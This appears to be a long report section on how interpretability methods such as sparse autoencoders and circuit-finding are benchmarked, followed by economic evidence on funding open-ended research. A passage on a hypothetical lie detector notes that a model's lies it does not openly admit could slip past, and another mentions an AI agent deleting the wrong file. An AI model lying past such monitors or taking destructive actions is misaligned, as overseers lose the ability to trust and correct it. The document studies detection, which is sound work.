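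An infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate entry for every possible list of activations. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 but explain nothing, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*. Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a faithful dictionary would activate both features on a text about pigs. An SAE can lower its L0 by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs", so that only one activates. The second feature will look like a mammal detector if someone checks only a few examples. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might work on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. A safety team that relied on such a feature to detect harmful requests could miss a whole category of them.

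Researchers also measure reconstruction by its effect on the model. They put the SAE's version of the activations back into the network and calculate the loss recovered. This works like the share explained in the 2023 dialogue, with the activations set to zero as the baseline. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.00 normally and 10.00 with zeros. An SAE that brings the loss down to 2.40 has recovered 7.60 of the 8.00 gap, or 95%.

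| Design | Active features (L0) | Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 2.40 | 95% |
| Old | 100 | 2.08 | 99% |
| New | 20 | 2.32 | 96% |

The old design needs five times as many features to gain four percentage points. The new design gains one point at the same sparsity, which is a publishable result. But the gain might have come from absorption, and the 2023 sceptic's objection still applies to the missing 4%.

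Many people competed on this score. Karvonen and colleagues list ten proposed SAE variants and say that most such improvements aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity. Results on whether people could interpret the features were often inconclusive or treated as secondary.

Google DeepMind's team, one of the competitors, looks back in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* at the period after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper in which Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer model. The team feels that it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could lead to a readable version of any activation. It established that SAEs could be applied to frontier models without anything breaking, and it found designs that recovered more loss, but it couldn't say what those gains meant. Zero error would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew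 how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

The team says that it learned far more from practical tasks, such as testing SAE probes on unfamiliar harmful requests, and that it would have progressed much faster by starting with them. It made this judgement in hindsight, after it had already changed direction, and the claim can't be tested. Still, the team is criticising its own work, and its complaint about the metric doesn't depend on memory, since anyone can see that the score doesn't detect the pig problem.

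### A broader benchmark, and an audit of it

SAEBench was an attempt to score SAEs on what their users care about. Karvonen, Nanda and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and measured each in eight ways. Some of the measurements test reconstruction and absorption. For automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which texts will activate the feature. Another test, RAVEL, checks whether researchers can use an SAE to change one fact without changing related ones, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Parisians. Spurious correlation removal is based on Marks's problem of the nurses and professors, and measures how much the classifier improves once researchers switch off the features for gender.

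The old score, reconstruction at a given sparsity, was a poor guide to the new ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested layers, were somewhat worse than the leading alternatives on that score but scored best on five of the eight measurements. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, but in most designs they were worse at keeping concepts apart.

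A year later, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, checked whether its measurements could be trusted. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference had to be noise. Some measurements barely changed, but others varied a lot, including one setting of targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off the features for one profession damages only the detector for that profession. The SAE averaged 0.094 on that setting. Two scores from single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before anyone could be confident that the difference was real, so a rival SAE would need to score almost twice as high.

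Chanin also scored SAEs during training, when they should be improving. Scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell at the metrics' largest settings, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data built from 16,384 known features, SAEs that recovered the features less well scored higher on spurious correlation removal at large settings. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

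Chanin then ran a test closer to designers' everyday work of comparing small variations on one design. It used four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Only seven of the 34 measurements could distinguish the variants with confidence. On nine of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who ran the benchmark once would have picked a variant that came first by luck.

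Some of SAEBench's conclusions probably hold despite Chanin's audit. The measurements agreed with one another moderately well when the SAEs were very different, so a large gap between two designs may be real. But Chanin would discard two of the five measurements on which the Matryoshka design won, and did not audit a third, absorption.

Four of the seven measurements that passed the test of similar SAEs measured reconstruction. Researchers had looked for alternatives because reconstruction didn't capture what they cared about. But it is still among the most precise things they can measure, so someone who needs a clear result by a deadline has a reason to go back to it. The most reliable alternative was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five, so better measurement seems possible for people willing to assemble a lot of data.

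SAEBench can't measure everything that makes an SAE useful. Most of its tests need concepts that are already labelled, such as professions or languages, which Karvonen and colleagues say are a small part of what a language model represents. A researcher who used an SAE to discover a concept nobody had thought of would not score any higher on those tests. Google DeepMind's team now thinks this kind of discovery is what SAEs do best.

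### Scoring explanations of a computation

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) noticed that researchers tended to test each new method in their own way. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) compares a wider range of methods on the same tasks and models, and bases the final scores on test data that competitors can't see.

One half of MIB is about finding circuits. A method ranks the connections in a network by their importance to a task. Researchers keep the top-ranked connections, replace the activations on all the others with their values on an altered input, and measure how much of the model's behaviour is left:

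faithfulness = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of whole model − score of empty circuit)

They repeat this for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and combine the results, so a method can't win by finding one good circuit at a convenient size.

The other half tests whether a method can locate a particular variable. To add 17 and 25, a person writes down 2 and carries 1. If a model does the same, some of its features should record the carry. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method has found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

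A supervised method, which uses the variable to learn its features, did best overall on this half. SAE features were no better than the model's raw neurons. Mueller and colleagues took the benchmark's ability to separate good methods from bad ones as evidence of real progress in the field.

They also describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and theirs leaves out several things. Competitors don't form their own hypotheses. They look for the carry because the organisers guessed that models carry, and they earn no points for discovering that a model adds in some other way. On addition in Gemma 2, the four leading methods all averaged between 31% and 33%, which could mean that the methods are weak or that Gemma 2 doesn't add by carrying. The organisers also removed every question that the model got wrong. That is reasonable for a test of the carry,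 but it means competitors earn nothing on this half of the benchmark for explaining mistakes, which is mostly what safety teams want.

Finally, the tasks have short inputs and answers about one word long. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) says that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and asks how far the methods help with AI agents. An agent that deletes the wrong file has usually taken many steps first. Lindsey's team investigates incidents of this kind.

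*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest built on MIB, in which competitors improved on the original results. More flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables, but a method that can fit almost any pattern may find a variable that isn't there.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse form of the same problem.

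Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activations that differed between positive and negative ones. They found statistically significant correlations, and a simple probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. Standard statistical corrections remove the correlations. Without them, a researcher who makes 600 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 30 false discoveries. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it reads, but it doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

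*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from across the field. Other researchers trained SAEs on random networks and found features that looked interpretable. Methods for locating variables, like those MIB compares, can also produce explanations of random networks. A leaderboard would not show this unless somebody entered a random network as a control.

To run that control, a researcher only has to randomise the weights, repeat the analysis, and report how much better it does on the trained network. In the tests of probes, this removed some findings and made others considerably smaller, so a researcher who skips it may have a more impressive paper.

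Some false explanations would pass even this check. Large networks often contain several routes to the same answer, and each may be enough on its own. Suppose a model can complete a sentence correctly by either of two routes. One team finds the first, shows that it produces the right answer alone, and publishes it as the explanation. Another team does the same with the second. Both circuits pass a test of sufficiency, but both fail a test of whether removing the circuit stops the behaviour, because the other route takes over. The correct explanation includes both routes, but a team that stopped after its first success would have no reason to look for the other one.

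### Gao's case for stricter tests

Google DeepMind's team recommended practical tasks because of its experience with SAEs. Gao reached almost the opposite conclusion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks ambitious interpretability already has good ways to measure progress, and that the problem is how researchers value the results.

In one of his tests, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real values in the network with the predictions. If the explanation is complete, the network should work as well as before. This test is much harder to pass than SAEBench's automated one, in which a description only has to pick out the right texts. A description such as "active on French" might pass SAEBench's test while missing all the variation in how strongly the feature activates, and the network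 may use that variation.

His test for circuits is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations wherever an explanation implies that a swap should make no difference. Take the circuit for closing quotation marks, and suppose the explanation is that one component records the type of mark, another copies it to the end of the quotation, and nothing else matters. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a piece of text that opens with a single mark.
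2. Replace the activations of everything outside the two components with activations from unrelated text.
3. Replace the recording component's activations with the ones it has on a different text that also opens with a single mark.
4. Check whether the model still closes the quotation with a single mark, and repeat for many texts.

If performance drops in step 2, something outside the circuit was contributing. If it drops in step 3, the component was carrying more information than the explanation describes, perhaps the position of the mark as well as its type. The replacements are values that the network produces on some input. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier arguments that such values are better than zeros or random noise, which may push a network into states it never normally enters.

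According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has thought of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests, and he thinks progress should consist of moving to stronger ones over time. But moving to a stronger test can make better work look worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one team explains a behaviour and scores 90% on a lenient test. A second team finds a better explanation, which would have scored 97% on that test, but reports 40% on a strict one. Gao says that nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than earlier ones. He says the remedy is social and that researchers should value rigour much more.

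Both he and Google DeepMind say that people were competing on a test that was too easy to pass without understanding anything, but they disagree about what should replace it. A practical task can show whether partial understanding is useful yet, but it can't register the progress of a programme that is a third of the way to something useful. For a project that will take a long time to become useful, a strict internal test may be the only evidence of progress before the end. Anyone who wants to reserve money for such projects needs a test of this kind, because without one a funder can't tell slow progress from none.

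However, researchers can't use a test to rank methods if every method scores zero. On a somewhat easier test, a safety team wouldn't learn from a rise from 0 to 10% what it could now do. Google DeepMind had the same complaint about reconstruction error. Gao compares the situation to AI development, which progressed very quickly on imperfect benchmarks although nobody could define general intelligence. But a model that does better on a programming benchmark can usually write more working programs, which people want for their own sake, whereas a circuit that passes a stricter test may have no use until many other circuits pass it too.

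Even a strict test can pass a wrong explanation if it checks only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that also follows the same steps. For example, the network that does clock arithmetic combines angles, but a memorised table of all 144 sums on a twelve-hour dial would give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations at each layer, which would rule out the table. Causal scrubbing goes some way towards this by intervening inside the network, but it still usually scores an explanation on the network's output.

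### Practical tasks can mislead too

The lie detector that responds only to open admissions shows how a practical task can fail. If a benchmark contained 1,000 lies and the model openly reasoned about lying in 980 of them, the detector would score 98%. A team that kept improving it on this benchmark might never learn that it misses the lies the model doesn't admit to. The example is hypothetical, and Google DeepMind's team reports no measurement of how often its own tasks fail in this way. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own results, for instance by testing on a different kind of data.

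How much a task score means also depends on how it was obtained. In a footnote on the features for familiar people and things, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that there are many ways to cheat, since many steering vectors disrupt a model's willingness to answer. The team found the result interesting because the search that produced the features made no reference to refusing, which a reader couldn't learn from the size of the effect alone.

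The team also lets researchers choose a task after they have had their insight. That makes exploration easier, but it brings back the salmon's problem. If researchers with a worthless idea try ten unrelated tasks, each with a 5% chance of a false success, they have about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reader who hears only about the successful task can't tell the worthless idea from a good one. The researchers could fix much of this by reporting every task they tried, or by repeating the successful one on a new model.

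Lenient scores, strict tests and practical tasks therefore all have known ways of failing, but people notice some failures sooner than others. A company that deploys a poor lie detector may eventually notice the lies it misses, at least those that cause visible damage. People who rely on an SAE's reconstruction score won't get customer complaints if the score is misleading.

### The call for "actionable" research

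Some researchers want peer reviewers to ask what a paper lets people do. A workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was devoted to the idea, and Orgad and colleagues developed it into a general standard the following year. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability research, such as how to change a model, whether to deploy it, or when a doctor should trust it.

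They rate work on how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" rates low on both, while one that describes a method for editing a model's facts and shows that the method works rates high. They want authors to test the action themselves where possible, on realistic models, and to compare it with prompting and ordinary further training. They call it "grading on a curve" to compare interpretability methods only with one another.

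Judging work by its actionability would have exposed the weaknesses of SAEs much earlier. The 2021 lookup-table proposal would also have scored poorly. Orgad and colleagues themselves put it in the lowest category, even though it led to an editing method. They say that exploratory work should continue and that actionability is something to track, not a requirement. A reviewer who has twelve papers to read and can accept only three may treat it as a requirement anyway. If the conference's review form scores actionability, the 2021 paper would lose points regardless of what the form's designers intended.

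Their standard is broader than safety because it also counts better model performance as a success, which some safety researchers regard as a side effect to avoid. A field that adopted this standard could become more useful and move towards debugging and product quality, where benefits are easiest to demonstrate.

### How much is known about incentives?

Orgad and colleagues say that conferences accept interpretability papers that present a new method with no application, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They add that interpretability has no equivalent of the benchmarks on which researchers must show the value of a new machine-learning method. These are the observations of a dozen experienced researchers, who give no acceptance rates for either sort of paper.

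Their one figure from a conference is that 21.8% of submissions to the ICML workshop on actionability were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is hard to interpret because the workshop's authors had probably tried harder than most to be actionable, and its reviewers were probably stricter. If every paper had three independent reviewers, each with only an 8% chance of objecting, about 22% of papers would be marked. The figure also covers all submissions, so it doesn't show which papers were accepted.

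A 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which Orgad and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring influence. It found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with changing how they train, design or test a model. That supports the claim that the field has had little practical effect, but it doesn't show that peer review is the cause, since the methods might not have been good enough to use.

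However, reviewers evidently can reward careful measurement. ICML accepted both SAEBench and MIB in 2025, although neither offered a new way to interpret a model and both reported some poor results for popular methods. Two papers are too few to establish a trend.

Peer review also has limited power over this field because much of the work never goes through it. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in its own series, and Google DeepMind's manifesto and Gao's reply appeared as online posts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, marks formally published work in one colour and work without peer review in another. Conference standards probably affect universities more than company teams, because a company researcher can ignore reviewers if her manager is satisfied, while a doctoral student usually can't.

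The same survey proposes a common framework with five dimensions for judging mechanistic claims, but still lists evaluation among the field's open problems. For now, anyone who awards jobs or grants based on scores is relying on measures the field hasn't agreed on.

Most claims about the field's incentives are personal accounts from people with a stake in the matter. Orgad and colleagues want more applications and Gao wants rigorous circuits, and each thinks the field under-rewards that work. Google DeepMind's team wants simple methods and reports a strong bias, which it admits to sharing, towards "exciting" and "fancy" ones. All three could be right, because a reviewer might well prefer a novel method with a high score on an easy test to any of these kinds of work. But people who think others undervalue their kind of work would also be likely to make such complaints.

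Conference organisers have the reviews and decisions for every submission, so they could check whether interpretability papers are more likely to be accepted if they demonstrate a use, include simple baselines or run a control on a random network. Independent readers could label the papers for these features. Funders don't have to wait for the results. Money for newcomers has already paid for some of the work that found weaknesses in the field's favourite score. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench in the MATS training programme, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Chanin's audit also lists MATS as an affiliation.

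## What does evidence from other sciences say about protecting open-ended research?

Interpretability researchers have little data on how funding affects their own field, but economists have studied the question in other sciences for more than sixty years. Much of their evidence concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The evidence suggests that some researchers do better work with more time and freedom than most grants allow, but it gives less support to keeping basic research apart from practical problems.

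### Why companies underinvest in basic research

Suppose a discovery would cost a company $10 million and be worth $30 million to everyone who could use it. If rivals can copy it, the company might earn only $5 million, so it won't do the research, even though society would have gained $20 million. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 developed this argument into the standard economic case for public funding of basic research.

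In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why companies do too little research. Research is risky, a company can capture only part of the value of what it learns, and knowledge costs almost nothing to share, so charging for it prevents some people from using it. Knowledge is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a finding until she has seen it, and then she no longer needs to pay. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research because its results mainly help other researchers and their value is the hardest to estimate or charge for.

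Nelson emphasised that nobody can predict which inventions a basic discovery will lead to. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he still thought that basic findings should be public, and that universities generally suit basic research better than companies because they are more likely to publish everything. But he thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, because researchers often had not even imagined the path their work would take and so could not have given it a probability.

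Arrow argued that when people know little about which approaches will work, they should start many different studies and drop the less promising ones as they learn more. This supports a varied field, but not guaranteeing any one programme permanent support.

### When the funder is also the user

A few AI companies pay for much of the interpretability research they use, which weakens parts of the argument. They can easily afford the risk because an interpretability team costs very little compared with training frontier models. They can also capture some of a finding's value by applying it to their own models first. Nelson argued in 1959 that companies with a wide range of activities have more reason to do basic research because they are more likely to find a use for an unexpected result.

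However, having few rivals can also reduce a company's incentive to improve its product. Arrow compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses an invention to competing companies. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from $60 to $50. Competing companies sell 40 units at $60, so the inventor can charge them $10 a unit, or $400 in total. A monopolist would sell 20 units at $80 before the invention and 25 at $75 after it. Its profit would rise from $400 to $625, so the invention is worth only $225 to it. If every company could use the invention for free, customers would gain $450.

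AI companies compete with one another, so they are not monopolists in this sense. The bigger problem is that they don't receive most of the benefit of safety. If interpretability research prevented an AI system from causing a disaster, most of the people it protected would never have paid the company anything. Companies therefore have too little reason to fund safety research, even if they can keep every finding to themselves.

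This applies to near-term safety work as well. A detector that stops a model from attacking strangers' computers also benefits people who are not customers, so the argument supports outside funding for both kinds of research and doesn't determine how to divide the money. Basic research has a stronger claim to that funding if companies capture less of its value than they do of near-term work, which is likely when a finding helps researchers everywhere but fixes no fault in a current model.

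Companies have nevertheless paid for a lot of basic interpretability research and published it. Arrow recognised that people fund and do research for reasons other than money, and concern about safety is one such reason. But a company that does basic research voluntarily can stop, and it can restrict who builds on the results. Nelson similarly complained that patents on basic science let their owners keep rival researchers out. Companies that keep their models' weights private have the same power over research on those models, even without a patent.

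### How to encourage exploration

Protected funding is a kind of insurance against failure, and insurance can make people careless. In Arrow's example, a homeowner takes fewer precautions against fire once the house is insured. Insurers often cover only part of a loss for this reason. A researcher who is certain to keep her funding might likewise work less hard, or persist with an idea that has plainly failed.

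Punishing failure has a cost too, as Manso (2011) showed in *Motivating Innovation*. In his model, a worker has two periods in which to succeed or fail. She can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, p, or try a new one with a lower expected chance, e. If the new method succeeds in the first period, she becomes more optimistic about it and uses it again, with an expected chance of q. If it fails, she returns to the familiar method. Leaving aside the effort each method takes, the new one is worth trying if

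e ≥ p / (1 + q − p).

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one either works 80% of the time or never works. A single success proves that the new method is the good kind, so q is 0.8 and the formula requires e to be at least 0.38. The worker should therefore try the new method if there is at least a 48% chance that it is the good kind. She would accept a 38% chance of success in the first period, rather than the familiar method's 50%, because what she learns could help her in the second.

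If an employer dismisses people after one failure, an employee has a reason to stick with the familiar method, because she will never get to use what she learns from failing with a new one. Manso found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The employer must also commit to the contract in advance and give timely feedback. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which such pay schemes encouraged innovation.

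The threat of dismissal discourages both exploration and doing no work at all, and either effect can be larger, so the result does not imply that employers should never dismiss anyone.

Manso's model also assumes that an employer may have to persuade people to explore. If interpretability researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, as Nanda and colleagues fear, a funder who tolerates early failure from everyone may get more exploration than it wants. Manso's advice better fits a researcher who needs a paper within four months to get her next job, because enjoying exploratory work doesn't remove that pressure.

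### The Howard Hughes comparison

Long-term support seems to have led American life scientists to produce more outstanding work, according to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The paper studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a philanthropy that pays selected scientists to work at their own universities and lets them change direction freely. The institute appoints them for five years at a time, is usually lenient at the first renewal, and winds down their funding gradually if it ends their support. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, funds a project with aims set in advance, usually for three to five years, and is hard to renew if the project fails.

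Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists appointed by Hughes with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Hughes chooses scientists who are already very successful, so a comparison with the average NIH grantee would have been misleading. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from her career up to that point, including her publications. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled likely appointees, and compared how the two groups' work changed after the appointments.

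Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and about 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more. They had more failures too, with about 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least successful earlier work, after adjustment for the papers' age.

These figures suggest that failures rose roughly in line with total output, while the number of highly successful papers rose much faster. A funder who counted only the failures would have underestimated the programme. However, the study could count only published failures, so it would have missed an idea that a Hughes investigator abandoned after three years without writing a paper.

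The study was not randomised. Hughes's selectors may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show, such as an exciting experiment still in progress, and some of the scientists they chose might have flourished without Hughes's support. Hughes also gave its investigators money, prestige, freedom and feedback at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Prestige could have raised citations without improving the research.

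Money may explain less of the difference than one might expect. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional paper over the next five years. This makes it more plausible that the Hughes programme's terms mattered as well as its generosity. It doesn't show that grants are nearly useless, because unsuccessful applicants may have found other money and one paper can be very important.

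Even if those terms caused the whole difference, the finding covers fewer than a hundred exceptional biologists. An interpretability funder could also find people with unusually good records, but the field is young, so there has been less time to see whose judgement is good. The evidence is stronger for giving long appointments to a few proven researchers than for giving everyone the same freedom.

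### Moving scientists to new topics

Scientists may be slow to follow when funders change their priorities. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) examines NIH competitions that each reserved about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and inferred the cost of changing direction from scientists' decisions about whether to enter. He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, which is more than any common NIH grant pays.

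The American Economic Association published a chart of his results that shows the same reluctance. Scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how similar the topic was to their earlier work than on the amount of money.

Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more and moved closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years, so the grants had not permanently changed the scientists' interests.

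Directing research may still be worth the money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants might more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar.

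The dollar amounts probably don't carry over to interpretability. A biologist may need new equipment, staff and years of training to change topics, while an interpretability researcher can use much of the same software to study a circuit or train a probe. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities substantially within about a year.

Unlike a company, though, a philanthropy can't tell researchers what to work on. If basic researchers leave the field or spend years on other problems, an outside funder might have to pay a lot to bring them back. That is a reason to keep some basic research going even when most people think other work is more urgent. It is also a reason for funders to recruit newcomers, who have not yet specialised, for near-term work.

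### Following grants to their uses

A funder who looks only for direct products will miss much of what research contributes. Li, Azoulay and Sampat examined 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, reports that 8.4% of the grants directly produced a patent, while about 30.8% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. Basic and applied grants helped generate patents about equally often, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017).

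A citation doesn't prove that a company needed the research, and the NIH may have funded topics that were about to become profitable. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses the second problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Reviewers score the applications, and each part of the NIH funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so luck largely decides which ones get money. If ten applications in one research area fall near the cutoff, about five should be funded. If seven are funded, the area has received two extra grants almost at random.

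Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 additional private-sector patents, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents concerned a disease other than the one the grant was for, so a funder who checked only the original disease would have missed them.

The study followed the patents from 1980 to 2012 without assuming how long a discovery takes to become useful, because earlier economists had found "long and variable lags". The cancer drug Gleevec, for example, drew on decades of publicly funded research into gene mutations and signals within cells. If every project had been judged after 18 months, much of that research would have been counted as a failure.

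Unexpected uses of research are less clearly good in AI, however, because interpretability findings have also helped people build more capable models. The patent studies support basic interpretability research only if its unexpected uses are mostly good.

### Understanding and usefulness together

Many important discoveries came from people who wanted both to understand something and to solve a practical problem. The political scientist Donald Stokes sorted research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether practical uses influence what people study. He called the category that meets both conditions Pasteur's Quadrant, after Louis Pasteur, who wanted to know what caused disease and how to prevent it. Niels Bohr, by contrast, studied the atom mainly to understand it, and Thomas Edison developed products without much interest in the underlying science.

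After studying the history of the transistor, Nelson gave up the view that basic researchers work with little thought of practical uses. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realised that the theory of semiconductors was wrong or incomplete. The practical project had led him to a basic question he might not otherwise have asked, and his work on the theory contributed to a Nobel Prize.

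Nelson says that most modern research, including at universities, is in fields defined partly by their uses, such as cancer research and computer science. In two surveys, executives in charge of industrial research mostly named such fields as having contributed most to their success. Executives may overlook the less visible contributions of fields such as mathematics, but the surveys suggest that practical aims are compatible with valuable academic research.

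This is good evidence for much of what Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams now do, such as Anthropic's research on generalisation. It is weaker evidence for requiring a result within months. Pasteur's field had a practical purpose, but that does not mean each experiment had to produce a treatment by a fixed date. A funder could choose topics for their relevance to safety and still let researchers take years over them.

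### Six ways to protect basic research

Funders can protect interpretability research in several ways, and each deals with a different pressure.

| Form of protection | What it protects against | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of a team's time | Urgent requests that displace slow work | Fewer people on current problems | Managers take the time back in a crisis |
| Long grants to people | Having to promise results in advance | A poor choice ties up money for years | Funders back people who are already famous |
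| Open calls | A few companies deciding what to study | Time spent on applications and reviews | Reviewers prefer safe proposals |
| Prizes | Having to justify an unusual method | Several teams may pay for the same work | Teams without money can't compete |
| Shared infrastructure | Lack of computing power or models to study | High spending on equipment and staff | The models become outdated |
| Review at set dates | Cancellation after an early setback | Failing work continues until the date | Renewal becomes automatic or too strict |

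A company with 15 interpretability researchers could reserve 20% of its team's time for basic research, the equivalent of three full-time people. This would preserve some basic research without exempting the whole team from practical demands. Manso's result suggests that a commitment matters more than good intentions. If managers can reclaim that time whenever a model misbehaves, researchers will avoid problems that take years. The company could make its commitment more credible by publishing the share each year. It would also do better to have three people do basic research full-time than to give all 15 one day a week for it, because urgent work would easily take up that day.

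Long grants to people have the best evidence behind them, from the Howard Hughes comparison, but they reduce the number of people a funder can try. If a researcher and her computing cost £400,000 a year, £10 million would pay for five five-year grants or twelve two-year ones. Arrow's advice to start with many approaches favours the shorter grants, while Manso's favours the longer ones. A funder could begin with twelve people and extend the grants of the most promising, as long as it didn't judge promise by immediate safety results.

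Open calls can find people whom a company or a well-known funder would overlook, but they take a lot of work. If each of the 800 or so applications to the Alignment Project took two weeks, applicants spent about 31 years of work, over 90% of it on proposals that received nothing. Myers's results also suggest that a call will mostly attract people who already work on something similar, so it may not bring many mathematicians or neuroscientists into interpretability unless the grants are large.

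A prize rewards a result however someone obtained it, so a researcher doesn't have to persuade a committee that a strange idea is promising. But judges must be able to check the result. A funder could offer a prize for explaining one of the Alignment Research Center's tiny networks, with strict tests announced in advance, but "understand a frontier model" would be too vague a goal. Even with strict tests, people might find a way to pass without understanding the network.

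In a comment on Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch described how prizes shift the risk to competitors. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money. The military tested them and gave the winner a production contract, while the losers got nothing. Later the military chose between designs on paper, which gave companies an incentive to exaggerate what their aircraft would do and how soon. Interpretability funders also choose whether to reward results or proposals. If five equally good teams would each spend $400,000 to compete, a $1 million prize is worth only $200,000 to each on average, so none has a financial reason to enter. The prize would have to be worth at least $2 million, or come with a small grant for each team.

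Shared infrastructure, such as the computing cluster at Northeastern University, lowers the cost of trying unusual ideas. This fits Nelson's view, in the abstract of *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, that basic findings should be available to everyone because nobody can predict who will use them. But shared infrastructure doesn't pay researchers' salaries or prevent employers from stopping their work. It would also do little for research on the newest private models unless their developers agreed to provide access.

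Reviews at set dates work best when combined with another form of protection, such as a long grant. Hughes investigators faced reviews too, but only after several years. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration also sets a review date, but it leaves much less time to recover from a bad start. Manso's emphasis on feedback suggests that a funder should comment on the work more often than it decides whether to end it. For example, it could discuss a project every six months but promise not to withdraw the money for two years. The researchers and the funder should agree at the start on what evidence would justify continuing, such as a stricter test of an explanation. Otherwise, the funder may ask for a working safety tool at the review, and researchers who expect that will avoid basic work from the beginning.

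### Fields without a deadline

Most of this evidence comes from fields where a result is still useful if it arrives ten years late. The patent studies count a paper's contribution to a patent whether it comes after two years or twenty. If powerful AI arrives soon, a late result in interpretability may be worth much less. The studies can't show how much of the benefit would remain if results after a certain date were excluded.

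Even in Manso's simple model, exploration is worth more when there is more time to use what it finds. With two periods, the new method was worth trying if it had at least a 48% chance of being the good kind. With ten periods, and still only one trial to decide whether to return to the familiar method, a 17% chance would be enough, because a successful method could be used nine more times. People with little time left should therefore be choosier about which long shots they try. The Howard Hughes result might look quite different if scientists had only one five-year term to produce something useful.

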